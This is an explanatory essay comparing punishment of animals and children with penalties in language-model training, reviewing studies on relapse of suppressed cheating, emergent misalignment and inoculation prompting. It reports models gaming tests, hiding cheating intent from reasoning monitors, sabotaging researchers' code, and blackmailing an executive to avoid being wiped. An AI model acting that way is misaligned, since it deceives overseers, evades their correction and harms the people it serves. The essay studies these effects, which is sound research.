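The other kind of model misbehaved without any cue. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had found that such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by suggesting expired medications to someone who is bored. When the trained model answered eight open-ended prompts, a separate language model judged 29.5% of the answers misaligned, meaning clearly contrary to human values.

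The researchers used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints to suppress hint-following. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate sound reasoning and correct answers. In GRPO, it wrote four answers to each question and received +1 for the correct option, −1 for the one the hint suggested and −0.2 for anything else. Because this combines a reward with a penalty, the results can't isolate the effect of the penalty. The model trained on insecure code had no cue that the researchers could target, so they used 500 general questions about safety, with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. The GRPO reward here was the judge's score.

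### Practising recovery

Their own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), is a version of GRPO that also starts from half-finished misbehaviour. It works as follows:

1. The misbehaving model writes 50 answers to each training question, and the researchers keep those that contain the bad behaviour.
2. During training, they cut one of these answers off at a random point and have the current model continue from there.
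3. They score only the continuation, and compare it with other continuations of the same fragment.
4. They also train on ordinary answers written from the beginning, as in GRPO.

In the cheating task, a fragment might end just after the model notices the hint. A continuation receives a high reward if it returns to the problem and reaches the correct answer. Comparing continuations of the same fragment with each other matters because continuing well from a bad start is harder than starting fresh, so most recoveries would look poor against a shared average.

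Ordinary GRPO gives the model little practice at recovering once it has started to cheat. For example, a model might start to cheat in 1% of its answers and follow through 95% of the time, so that it cheats in under 1% of answers overall. Only about 40 of 4,000 training answers would show the start of cheating, so training would hardly affect whether the model follows through. If later training then made it start to cheat in 40% of answers, it would follow through in 38% of all answers. If it had learned to recover four times out of five, that figure would be only 8%.

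### How much of the misbehaviour came back

The researchers continued training the suppressed models in two ways. They used 6,000 mathematics and programming examples that had nothing to do with hints, and separately they reused the examples that had originally taught the cheating. These are the rates of hint-following for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs:

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
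| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

GRPO and supervised fine-tuning gave nearly identical results throughout. The behaviour returned just as much in a model trained only to imitate good answers, so its return is not a weakness specific to training with penalties.

The rise after unrelated training is small in absolute terms. The GRPO model answers about 112 of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, so the increase from 6.6% to 12.4% is from about seven questions to about fourteen. Both rates are well below the original model's 26.1%.

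PEARL did best on this model, and practice at recovery seems to be part of the reason. Seeing half-finished cheating was not enough by itself. A model fine-tuned to continue it with a fixed correction and then the right answer followed hints 35.4% of the time after 2,000 cheating examples, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. PEARL's advantage may come from having the model find its own ways to recover.

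On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, PEARL did worse than supervised fine-tuning. After 500 cheating examples, both models followed hints about 7.5% of the time, but after 2,000 the fine-tuned model followed them much less than the PEARL model did. He et al. suggest that fine-tuning is hard to beat when developers know the exact cue and can write examples that target it.

GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B. The model still followed hints 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell to 25.1%. It had begun with very few correct answers to hinted questions, so most groups of four answers probably gave GRPO little to compare. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand prevented the collapse. Further training does not always bring a bad behaviour back. Surprisingly, unrelated training reduced the collapsed model's hint-following from 74.8% to 5.2%.

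For the model trained on insecure code, the differences between methods were larger. The GRPO and PEARL models in this table had a short round of supervised fine-tuning first. The figures are the shares of misaligned answers:

| | Before retraining | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
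| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Here suppression from GRPO was clearly more durable than suppression from supervised fine-tuning. Unrelated training did not bring the misalignment back, whichever method had suppressed it. The suppression also carried over to questions that were not in the safety training, both the eight test prompts and a further 48. On those 48, the PEARL model gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time before retraining on 18,000 examples and 2.0% afterwards.

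The same language model had both supplied the reward and judged the results, so the PEARL model might only have learned to write answers that this model scored well. The researchers therefore had three other models judge the answers. One rated 0.5% of the PEARL model's answers as misaligned after 18,000 examples, compared with 6.5% for GRPO and 13.3% for supervised fine-tuning. The other two also rated PEARL much better.

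PEARL generates up to three times as many answers per question as GRPO, an advantage the table doesn't show. When the researchers let GRPO generate equally many and left out the initial fine-tuning for both, 1.5% of GRPO's answers and 0.12% of PEARL's were misaligned after 18,000 examples, or about twelve answers against one in a test of 800. Extra sampling therefore explains some of PEARL's lead but probably not all of it.

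### Stored behaviour or fresh learning

When cheating returns after a model is trained on 2,000 examples of it, the model may be recovering an old habit or learning a new one from the examples. The GRPO model reached 36.3% after this training, compared with 70.3% for the original model trained on the same examples. Taken alone, these figures suggest that suppression roughly halved the examples' effect.

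That comparison is unfair, because the original model received far more training on them. It went through the examples three times in batches of 32, which makes about 188 updates to the weights. The retraining went through them once in batches of 128, which makes about 16. The two also started from different levels:

| | Start | End | Rise | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 26.1% | 70.3% | 44 points | about 188 |
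| Retraining after GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 30 points | about 16 |

Measured this way, the suppressed model seems to have picked up cheating remarkably fast, which may or may not mean that much of the old habit survived. The original model might also have gained 30 points in its first 16 updates, since models often learn most in the first few updates and an update based on 128 examples is more reliable than one based on 32. To settle the question, researchers would have to give exactly the same 16 updates to an original model that had never learned to cheat.

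The insecure-code experiment seems to include such a comparison. The original model in that table starts at 1.5%, so it had apparently never learned from insecure code, and it received the same retraining as the others. It became misaligned faster than any of the three suppressed models. After 18,000 examples, the GRPO model had not reached the level that the original model passed within the first 2,000. The suppressed models showed no sign of the quick relearning that would reveal a stored habit.

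As with the punished rats, slow relearning doesn't prove that the habit was gone. The suppressed models had been trained on 500 safety questions that weren't in the original model's training, and this could have held back an intact tendency or made it harder to learn bad behaviour from scratch. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same safety training before training it on the insecure code.

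The rise in hint-following after unrelated training is better evidence that some tendency to follow hints had remained in the model. The 6,000 mathematics and programming examples did not teach hint-following, yet the rate nearly doubled in the GRPO model. But GPT-OSS-20B followed hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, so the model may have been drifting back towards its original behaviour rather than recovering the trained habit. Either way, ordinary later training can weaken the suppression without the developer intending it.

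### Later training that rewards the misbehaviour

Retraining on examples of misbehaviour is a severe test, and most developers would not do it on purpose. But they might use reinforcement learning with a faulty reward, which can teach a model to misbehave without any bad examples. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether earlier training could prevent this. They first taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including ones against causing harm and gaming evaluations. This training used invented documents, example answers and reinforcement learning in which a second model judged whether the answers followed the rules.

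The researchers then rewarded the model for breaking the rules. In the experiment with harmful requests written as mathematics, the earlier training delayed the change but did not stop it. After 60 steps, models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests, compared with 82% for the model that had not. After 120 steps the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the rules on other prompts kept the rate to 65%. A model that had learned every rule except the one against harm resisted about as well, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

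The rules also did not prevent reward hacking. After training on programming tasks with faulty tests, the ordinary model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with rules learned to cheat too. But on short written tasks unlike those in training, the models with rules still cheated less often than the ordinary model, so some of the earlier suppression had survived in situations that the later rewards did not cover.

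Traces of the rules also remained in the models' reasoning. The models that had learned the rules preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife is "just a small weapon". The ordinary model did this for only 34%.

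## Why punishment may breed aggression, and whether models have a counterpart

The retraining experiments tested whether an old behaviour comes back. According to the popular claim, harsh punishment also produces a new one, by making children more aggressive even if their parents punished them for something else. The association between punishment and aggression is small once researchers adjust for earlier behaviour, and it may not be causal. But psychologists have proposed several ways punishment could cause aggression. Pain may provoke fighting, the child may copy the parent, the two may train each other to escalate, or the child may come to resent the parent. The conditions for these explanations are usually absent when a model is penalised in training.

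### Fighting provoked by pain

In 1962, Roger Ulrich and Nathan Azrin put pairs of rats in a small chamber and shocked them through the floor. The rats reared up, faced each other and struck out. Other experiments found similar fighting in cats and squirrel monkeys. When experimenters let an animal press a bar with a companion nearby, the companion's presence alone barely disturbed the pressing, and attacks came only when there were shocks.

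"Fighting" may be too strong a word for what shocked rats do. Takahashi and Blanchard (1978), in *Shock and defensive fighting in the rat*, analysed films of shocked rats and saw almost nothing that resembled a dominant rat attacking an intruder. In "fights", the rats most often struck towards the other rat with their front legs. When a shock led to no fight, they made the same movement without aiming it. The aimed strikes came mostly when a shock reached a rat already standing in a defensive boxing posture, and the rats' bites resembled those of rats under attack. Takahashi and Blanchard concluded that the rats were mainly defending themselves while their legs jerked by reflex.

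These experiments only weakly support the idea that punishment makes an animal aggressive later. The shocks didn't depend on anything the rats did, so they were not punishment in the behavioural sense, and the fighting happened around the time of the shocks, not days afterwards. Punishment can even suppress this kind of aggression. Behaviorist Book Club's *Punishment of shock-induced aggression* summarises a 1969 experiment in which Ulrich and colleagues shocked squirrel monkeys on the tail, which made the monkeys bite a rubber hose. When each bite also triggered a shock to the teeth, biting almost stopped, and it rose again when those shocks ended.

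A penalty could provoke a model in this way only if the model registered it while it could still act. Normally it can't, because the training program calculates the penalty after the model has finished its output and then changes the weights, and the next prompt contains no record of either step.

### Imitation

A parent who smacks a child also shows the child how to hit. Albert Bandura's experiments are the usual evidence that children copy aggression. In 1961, Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross had nursery-school children watch an adult beat an inflatable doll. When later left with the doll, many of the children copied the adult's blows and words. *Side Effects and Problems with Punishment*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Idaho, claims that imitation is usually how one generation passes its punishments on to the next. But the adult in Bandura's experiment attacked a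 toy and did not punish the children, and hitting a doll is very different from hitting a classmate.

Bandura's 1965 follow-up bears more directly on suppression. The children watched a film of an adult attacking the doll, and in one version somebody then punished the attacker. Children who saw that version copied the attack less. But when the experimenter offered them treats for every act they could reproduce, they did about as well as the others, so they had learned the behaviour and had been holding it back.

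A penalty is only a number, so it gives a model nothing to copy, but models do copy the text they train on, and the effects can spread further than anyone intends. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without telling them. When asked a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

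The researchers also tried examples in which the user asks for flawed code for a security class. The code was the same, but the model trained on these examples did not become hostile. The model trained on the first set had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that deceives its users, as well as how to write bad code. That first experiment is the clearest case of narrow training producing a broadly hostile model, but it involved no penalties. The model learned by imitation, and every update made bad answers more likely.

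### Escalation between parent and child

Gerald Patterson's coercion theory attributes children's aggression to punishment that fails. *Adult Maltese Women’s Understanding of How Childhood Domestic Violence Has Impacted Their Relationships with Their Parents and Siblings* describes the typical cycle. A parent reprimands a child, the child behaves worse, and the parent gives up to make it stop. The child learns that behaving worse ends a reprimand, and the parent learns to give up. Abusive parents also tend to respond inconsistently to disobedience, and to use force when they do respond.

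Suppose a mother lets her son off his chores after one whine in ten, but after six outbursts of hitting in ten. Hitting works six times as often, so he will probably hit more. If she then stops giving in to mild hitting, only fiercer attacks will work. *Expanding contingency learning models of aggression in youth* treats aggression more generally as behaviour maintained by its consequences, including the removal of a threat.

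This account does not require pain. A child could become aggressive if a parent never spanked but always gave in eventually, and might not if the parent punished consistently and never backed down. The theory also fits the finding that difficult children provoke more spanking, so it can explain part of the association between spanking and aggression without making spanking the main cause.

The learning rule in coercion theory applies to models almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning makes whatever avoids the penalty more common, as when a model moves from cheats that the detector catches to cheats that it misses. This doesn't reinforce aggression on programming tests, because hostility can't change the result. Aggression would be reinforced only if it could improve the score, for example if the grader were a second language model that gave higher scores to answers that threatened it. Researchers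 could test for this, but in the penalty experiments they have mostly counted cheating and lying.

### Resentment and retaliation

According to slides from the University of Idaho, the most undesirable side effect of punishment is damage to relationships, because the punished person tries to escape from the situation where it happens. A person may also retaliate. In the first experiment in *Aversive Learning and Trait Aggression Influence Retaliatory Behavior*, 33 participants learned to associate one target with two electric shocks, another with one and a third with none. When they could later shock the targets, they gave the most shocks to the target associated with two and the fewest to the target associated with none.

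The differences in how many shocks people gave were clearer than the differences in their skin responses, which the researchers used to measure learned fear. But people were retaliating against particular targets. They gave the fewest shocks to the target that had never been paired with a shock, so the experiment doesn't show that pain makes people more aggressive towards everybody, which is what the claim about punished children requires.

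A model could resent whoever penalises it only if it knew who that was and carried the knowledge from one training episode to the next. Reinforcement learning usually starts each episode afresh, and the model gets no record of its past scores. It can still form beliefs about its graders from what it reads, as the models in Højmark and colleagues' experiments did. In principle, a model could also read that its developers had treated it harshly, and then behave like a wronged character in a story. Researchers could test for resentment by giving models invented documents that describe such treatment.

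### How general the side effects are

Critics of punishment often cite Murray Sidman's 1989 book *Coercion and Its Fallout*. Sidman (1993), in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion*, defines coercion broadly, as control by punishment, by the threat of punishment or by its removal. The 1989 book's main objections to punishment are that suppression is temporary, that signals of punishment become punishing themselves, and that punishment leads to escape, aggression and attempts to control the punisher in return. Fontes and Shahan (2021) examined the available data on these objections in *Punishment and its putative fallout*. They consider the concerns reasonable, but found little strong evidence that these effects are "necessarily ubiquitous, long-lasting, or specific to punishment".

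Withholding a reward can lead to aggression even without punishment. Pigeons attack a nearby bird when their food stops coming. In a laboratory task, people punched more often and harder when pulling a knob did not earn a reward than when it did. A parent who replaced smacking with taking away treats might therefore still face some aggression.

In their reappraisal, Fontes and Shahan found no strong evidence of side effects, but this doesn't prove that punishment is safe. They ask for more experiments and for a theory that predicts when side effects will occur.

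Their paper has since been cited in a dispute about using electric shocks to treat severe self-injury and aggression. Blenkush, O'Neill and O'Neill (2023) defend the treatment in *Contingent Electric Skin Shock* and cite Fontes and Shahan against Sidman. They work at the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, which uses the treatment. Their main example is a client with 123,784 recorded destructive acts, whose problem behaviours they say stopped immediately when shocks began in 2019. Lerman (2023) opposes the treatment in *When Science Cannot Guide us*. Lerman served on a professional task force that recommended allowing it in extreme cases, but later decided that this was misguided because the evidence revealed serious ethical, clinical and practical problems.

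Neither side shows how often punishment causes aggression. One dramatic case can show that shocks sometimes stop violent behaviour, which Fontes and Shahan would not dispute. A treatment can also be unethical without having side effects, so showing that it is unethical does not show that it causes aggression.

### Failure and desperation inside a model

While a model works, its input often includes evidence of its failures but not its penalties. A coding model, for example, runs tests and reads which ones it failed. This is more like the situation of the pigeon whose food has stopped than that of the rat on the electrified floor. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined what happens inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in such situations.

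Researchers had a model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the matching stories and subtracted the average for all emotions to get a vector. They can measure how strongly a vector is present while the model works, or add it to the model's internal activity, which they call steering.

In one task, the model had to write a function that added up long lists faster than Python realistically can. The "desperate" vector strengthened as the tests kept failing, then weakened after the model passed them with a shortcut that works only for lists of evenly spaced numbers. To test whether the vector influences cheating, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model on seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. They added or subtracted vectors a tenth of the usual size of the model's internal activity.

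| Vector | Cheating when subtracted | Cheating when added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

They also had the model play an office assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the assistant wiped. Steering towards desperation, at half the strength, led to blackmail in 72% of attempts, and steering away from it led to none. Steering towards anger increased blackmail at moderate strength but reduced it at high strength, because the model then told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so not every unpleasant emotion makes it more likely.

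This is probably the closest thing to provoked aggression that researchers have found in a language model, but they produced it by adding a vector rather than by penalising the model. The experiments show that an internal state can make cheating and blackmail more likely, and the failed tests show that ordinary work can produce that state. A penalty might contribute indirectly if it blocked the easy cheats and left the model failing more often. Wong and colleagues found that models hacked less when their training problems were easier. The rewards alone can explain that result, but fewer failures might also have made the models less desperate, which the study did not measure.

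*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to calling these vectors functional emotions because an emotion in an animal reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors change its output without doing this. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no sign of a lasting mood. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and they respond to the emotions of the user or a fictional character as readily as to the assistant's. A child may stay angry for hours after a smack, but a model would have to find the reason for its anger again in the text it is processing.

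Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the model before and after its training as an assistant. After training, vectors for gloomy, brooding and reflective states were more active just before the model's replies, while those for playful, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate states were less active. The drop in spite and obstinacy is the opposite of what would be expected if training had made the model hostile. But this kind of training usually combines imitation, rewards and penalties, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of penalties.

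### Penalising displays of emotion

If desperation leads to cheating, developers might try to reduce cheating by penalising a model for sounding desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues call this "fraught". They expect that such training might teach the model to conceal the internal state rather than remove it, and that the concealment might spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. They also worry that a model with no representations of negative emotions might fail to recognise alarming situations.

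These are predictions, since Sofroniew and colleagues did not train a model this way, and they say they are highly uncertain about what developers should do. Their steering experiments make concealment plausible. In their example, a model cheated after they added desperation, but its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion. When they subtracted calm instead, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. A detector that looked for emotional language would have caught only the second case.

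In a related 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model kept cheating but mostly stopped stating the intention. This supports the prediction about concealment, but not the prediction that concealment would spread to other forms of dishonesty.

### Which differences matter for the comparison

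The comparison with pain and fear is weak because a model need not perceive its penalty. The comparison with concealment is much stronger, since concealment requires only that hidden misbehaviour scores higher than visible misbehaviour. This is true for a model trained with a poor detector, just as it is for a child whose parents believe a lie.

A model also can't distinguish a penalty from a missed reward. For a rat, getting a shock is very different from getting no food, but GRPO's updates depend only on the differences between rewards. If a penalised model became hostile, so would one whose rewards differed by the same amounts but never fell below zero. I think this is the best reason to doubt that penalties make models aggressive in the way punishment is supposed to make children aggressive. It doesn't apply when the prompt describes the penalty, because the model can then distinguish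 it from a missed reward.

Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues point out that animals also learn several things from one shock. A penalised model, by contrast, has only one rule for changing its weights, but its answers share those weights, so a penalty on one answer also affects others. Unintended effects are therefore likely in both animals and models, but the effects in rats are a poor guide to those in models.

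The end of penalties at deployment matters less than it might seem, because the claim about children is also largely about what they do when their parents are absent. The difference is in how the behaviour can return. A rat that presses the lever again may discover that the shocks have stopped, whereas a deployed model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from going unpenalised, so testing the limits doesn't make it bolder.

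Models may react to punishment more like people than rats do, because they have read many stories in which someone is treated harshly and takes revenge. Sofroniew and colleagues think that the emotion vectors come largely from this kind of text. If a prompt or a training document cast the model as the victim, it might retaliate as the characters do, without anything resembling pain. This reaction would depend on what the model had read about its training, not on the size of the penalties.

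### Three outcomes called "backfiring"

People who say a penalty backfired may mean that the same misbehaviour came back. This has happened in models, but He and colleagues saw cheating return just as much after training without penalties.

They may also mean that the model replaced one bad output with another. This is the best-documented outcome, and a poor detector makes it more likely. Penalised models have switched to cheats and lies that the detectors missed. Likelihood displacement can have a similar result even without a detector. In two models, it weakened refusals that training was meant to strengthen, but that doesn't mean the models had become hostile.

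If penalties affected models as punishment is claimed to affect children, a penalised model would develop a new hostile tendency. Nobody seems to have observed this. In the nearest relevant evidence, He and colleagues gave low scores to a misaligned model's bad answers, and the model became much less misaligned, even on new questions. However, the training targeted misalignment itself, so it would have suppressed any hostility that the low scores produced.

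Hostile behaviour has appeared after training that rewarded misbehaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues cite experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to hack rewards in real coding environments later cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged the researchers' code. If reward hacking can cause such hostility, a penalty that stopped the hacking might prevent it, but one that only taught the model to hack undetected would leave the cause in place.

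A fairly simple direct test would be to penalise a model for something unrelated to hostility, such as slow code, and then ask it the questions that Betley and colleagues used. Researchers would also need to ask the same questions of a copy that had learned to write fast code by imitation.

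## Rewarding or teaching the right behaviour instead

Researchers who study punishment usually recommend rewarding the animal or child for doing something else instead, as Azrin and Holz already recommended in 1966. This works well while the reward lasts. Developers have comparable methods for models, some of which need no detector for misbehaviour. But after training with these methods, misbehaviour can still return under certain prompts, and one method often made models more likely to flatter their users.

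### Another way to earn the reward

Mild shocks for pressing one lever work much better when a second lever also gives food, as Solomon noted, but the second lever reduces pressing on the first even without shocks. Animals tend to divide their responses roughly in proportion to the rewards each one brings, so if the first lever gives 20 pellets an hour and the second gives 60, the rat will make only about a quarter of its presses on the first.

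Therapists use the same principle with people. A child who can hardly speak may hit himself because adults then come to help or stop making demands. The therapist teaches him to ask for help or a break, perhaps by handing over a card, and makes sure that adults give him what he wants when he asks rather than when he hits himself. In 1985, Edward Carr and Mark Durand reported that teaching such requests reduced disruptive behaviour in four children with developmental disabilities.

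The old behaviour can return when the new one is no longer rewarded. Harold Leitenberg and colleagues showed this in rats in 1970. When one lever stopped producing food and another started, the rats largely abandoned the first. When the second lever stopped working too, they went back to the first, although it still produced no food. Psychologists call this resurgence. A rewarded alternative, like punishment, can therefore suppress a habit without erasing it. The child with the card may start hitting himself again if a new teacher ignores the card, so therapists often space the rewards out gradually.

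### Training parents

Parent training applies this advice to families. Parents learn to praise and reward good behaviour, give clear instructions and ignore minor misbehaviour. Most programmes also keep some mild punishment, such as time-out or the loss of a privilege, so their trials don't test reward alone. *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* (van der Oord and Tripp, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of programmes for children with behavioural disorders, which found better results in programmes that included praise, rewards, natural consequences or time-out. The programmes may also have differed in other ways, but the finding doesn't suggest that removing all punishment would improve them.

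Randomised trials of parent training generally find moderate to large reductions in disruptive behaviour. For children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the training reduces defiance and harsh parenting, but it does not significantly reduce ADHD symptoms when independent observers rate them.

It is less clear whether the benefits last. Van der Oord and Tripp report that the benefits for ADHD generally shrink after the training ends. One possible reason is that parents learn to reward good behaviour almost every time, which nobody can keep up in daily life, and only some programmes teach them to cut back gradually.

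Two years later, van der Oord also co-wrote a more optimistic commentary, *Why treatment is the best choice for childhood mental disorders* (Dekkers, Groenman and colleagues, 2022), which replied to a review that had found no convincing evidence of benefits beyond two years. The commentary cites 18 randomised trials of parent training for behavioural disorders that followed children for more than a year. The effects lasted on average, especially for children with more severe problems. It also cites a newer meta-analysis of 27 ADHD trials that found sustained improvements. However, only three of the 18 trials followed children for more than two years, and long follow-ups often lose the benefit of random assignment. The evidence for lasting effects is therefore fairly good for about a year and thin after that, though it is still better than the evidence for any lasting benefit from spanking.

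### Rewards also need a detector

In reinforcement learning, a bonus for honest solutions has the same expected effect as an equal penalty on cheats, so developers can't avoid the problems of penalties just by giving rewards instead. They still need a way to identify honest solutions, and a subtle cheat that is mistaken for one gets the bonus too.

Unlike an animal, a deployed model has fixed weights, so resurgence is not a risk unless somebody trains the model further.

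### How inoculation prompting works

Another approach changes the instructions the model sees during training and leaves the rewards or example answers alone. Two groups published it in October 2025: Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. They wanted to train models on examples that combine a useful skill with a bad habit, and have the models learn only the skill. The method has four steps:

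1. Researchers collect prompts and example answers. In one experiment, every answer was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result.
2. They add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the bad habit, for example that the code should pass the given test and fail on all other inputs. They don't change the answers.
3. They fine-tune the model on these prompts and answers.
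4. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

The softmax arithmetic suggests why instructing a model to cheat during training can prevent it from cheating later. In supervised fine-tuning, the raw score of an example answer rises by η × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. For a cheating answer, the rise is 0.99η if the model would cheat 1% of the time on the plain prompt, but only 0.2η if the instruction makes it cheat 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues similarly explain that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

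Consistent with this explanation, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that made a model misbehave more before training usually protected it better when used in training. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the model had never learned to follow instructions, so none of the instructions made it cheat beforehand.

### The first results

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on cheating in code, flattery in mathematics, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four, mostly without much loss of skill. When they trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, only on cheating programs, it became better at solving the problems properly than before training under two of the four instructions. It had probably learned from the cheating programs how to follow a request and write valid code.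 Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much less well.

Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

They also trained models on insecure code, which can make a model broadly hostile. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the hostility, but the models still wrote insecure code. This is roughly what the method should do, since the instruction described malice and not faulty code. Developers therefore need to know which behaviour they want to prevent.

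To inoculate a model against agreeing with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues told it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. In preliminary experiments, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

### Results in reinforcement learning

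These first experiments used fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own, and the results have been mixed. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested inoculation in their 2025 programming experiment, for instance by telling the model that its only aim was to pass the tests. The instructions gave modest protection, which varied widely between training runs. Some of the finished models rarely cheated without the instruction, while others had almost fully learned to cheat. The instruction that protected best also described the loophole, and it reduced programming performance the most. The ranking of the instructions is uncertain because each was tested in only three runs.

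In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the instruction. But the model solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training and only partly recovered, whereas with penalties it kept improving. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning also preserved performance better than inoculation did. Unlike inoculation, both methods require a way to recognise cheating, so inoculation may still be useful when developers have no reliable detector.

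He et al. inoculated a model while training it on insecure code, then gave it multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. It kept its accuracy on questions without hints but still followed many of the hints. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because the instruction was about malice, not hints, and the original model followed hints 32.6% of the time in the same test.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic saw wider hostility in models that had learned to cheat. The most encouraging result is that the same team substantially reduced this hostility through inoculation, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Inoculation can take the form of an instruction that presents cheating as acceptable. One such instruction, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), asks the model to cheat whenever it can, because this helps the researchers find faults in their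 training tasks. Training on invented documents is apparently not a substitute, since *Shallow Beliefs* finds that it does not inoculate against the misalignment that follows cheating.

### Misbehaviour that returns with the right prompt

An inoculated model may simply have learned to misbehave when its prompt resembles the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Without an instruction, the model behaved well on the usual questions, but it gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking or honest. The original model and one trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers when told the same.

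In another experiment, the researchers used examples in which the assistant's personal tastes match Adolf Hitler's. Without inoculation, the trained model said its name was Hitler in 31% of its answers to prompts in the examples' format. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of the ten models trained this way gave the name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent, but with it the rate was close to 100%. Even telling a model *never* to adopt an unexpected character often made the Hitler persona return. A differently worded inoculation prevented this except under prompts very close to its own wording, so the size of the problem depends on the instruction.

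As in renewal in rats, the behaviour returns in surroundings like those where the model learned it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a version of the method that uses an invented word as the instruction. The researchers asked the trained models for synonyms of the word, and one of them, "quarantine", raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

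The problem is probably smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, it gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. It gave none under similar or opposite instructions. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way from training on its own answers.

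Showing a model plenty of good behaviour can leave the same gap. Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested GPT-4o with and without a request to format its answers as computer code:

| Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
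| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

Good examples worked far better when they came after the bad ones than when they were mixed in with them. In the mixed training, even the model trained on 90% insecure code would have seemed safe to a developer who asked only plain questions.

Their results also qualify the finding that models stay harmless when the users in their training examples ask for flawed code for a security class. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

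### Recontextualisation

In 2025, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues developed a related method called recontextualisation, in which the model writes answers under one instruction and learns from them under another. For example, the model might answer under an instruction to be honest. The usual reward scores the answer, and the training program then updates the weights as if the prompt had asked the model to lie. If the reward wrongly favours a lie, the model learns to lie mainly when asked to. If the answer was honest, the model has in effect practised being honest even when told to deceive.

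The researchers tested recontextualisation in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment, using a detector that caught about 70% of lies. Recontextualised models lied less than models with ordinary training. But the researchers later found that the mismatched prompts had caused GRPO to ignore many updates, and that unrelated instructions worked about as well. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the model changing less. They have since recommended a different calculation. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, recontextualisation had no advantage. It reduced lying from 11.2% to 6.0%, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.4%.

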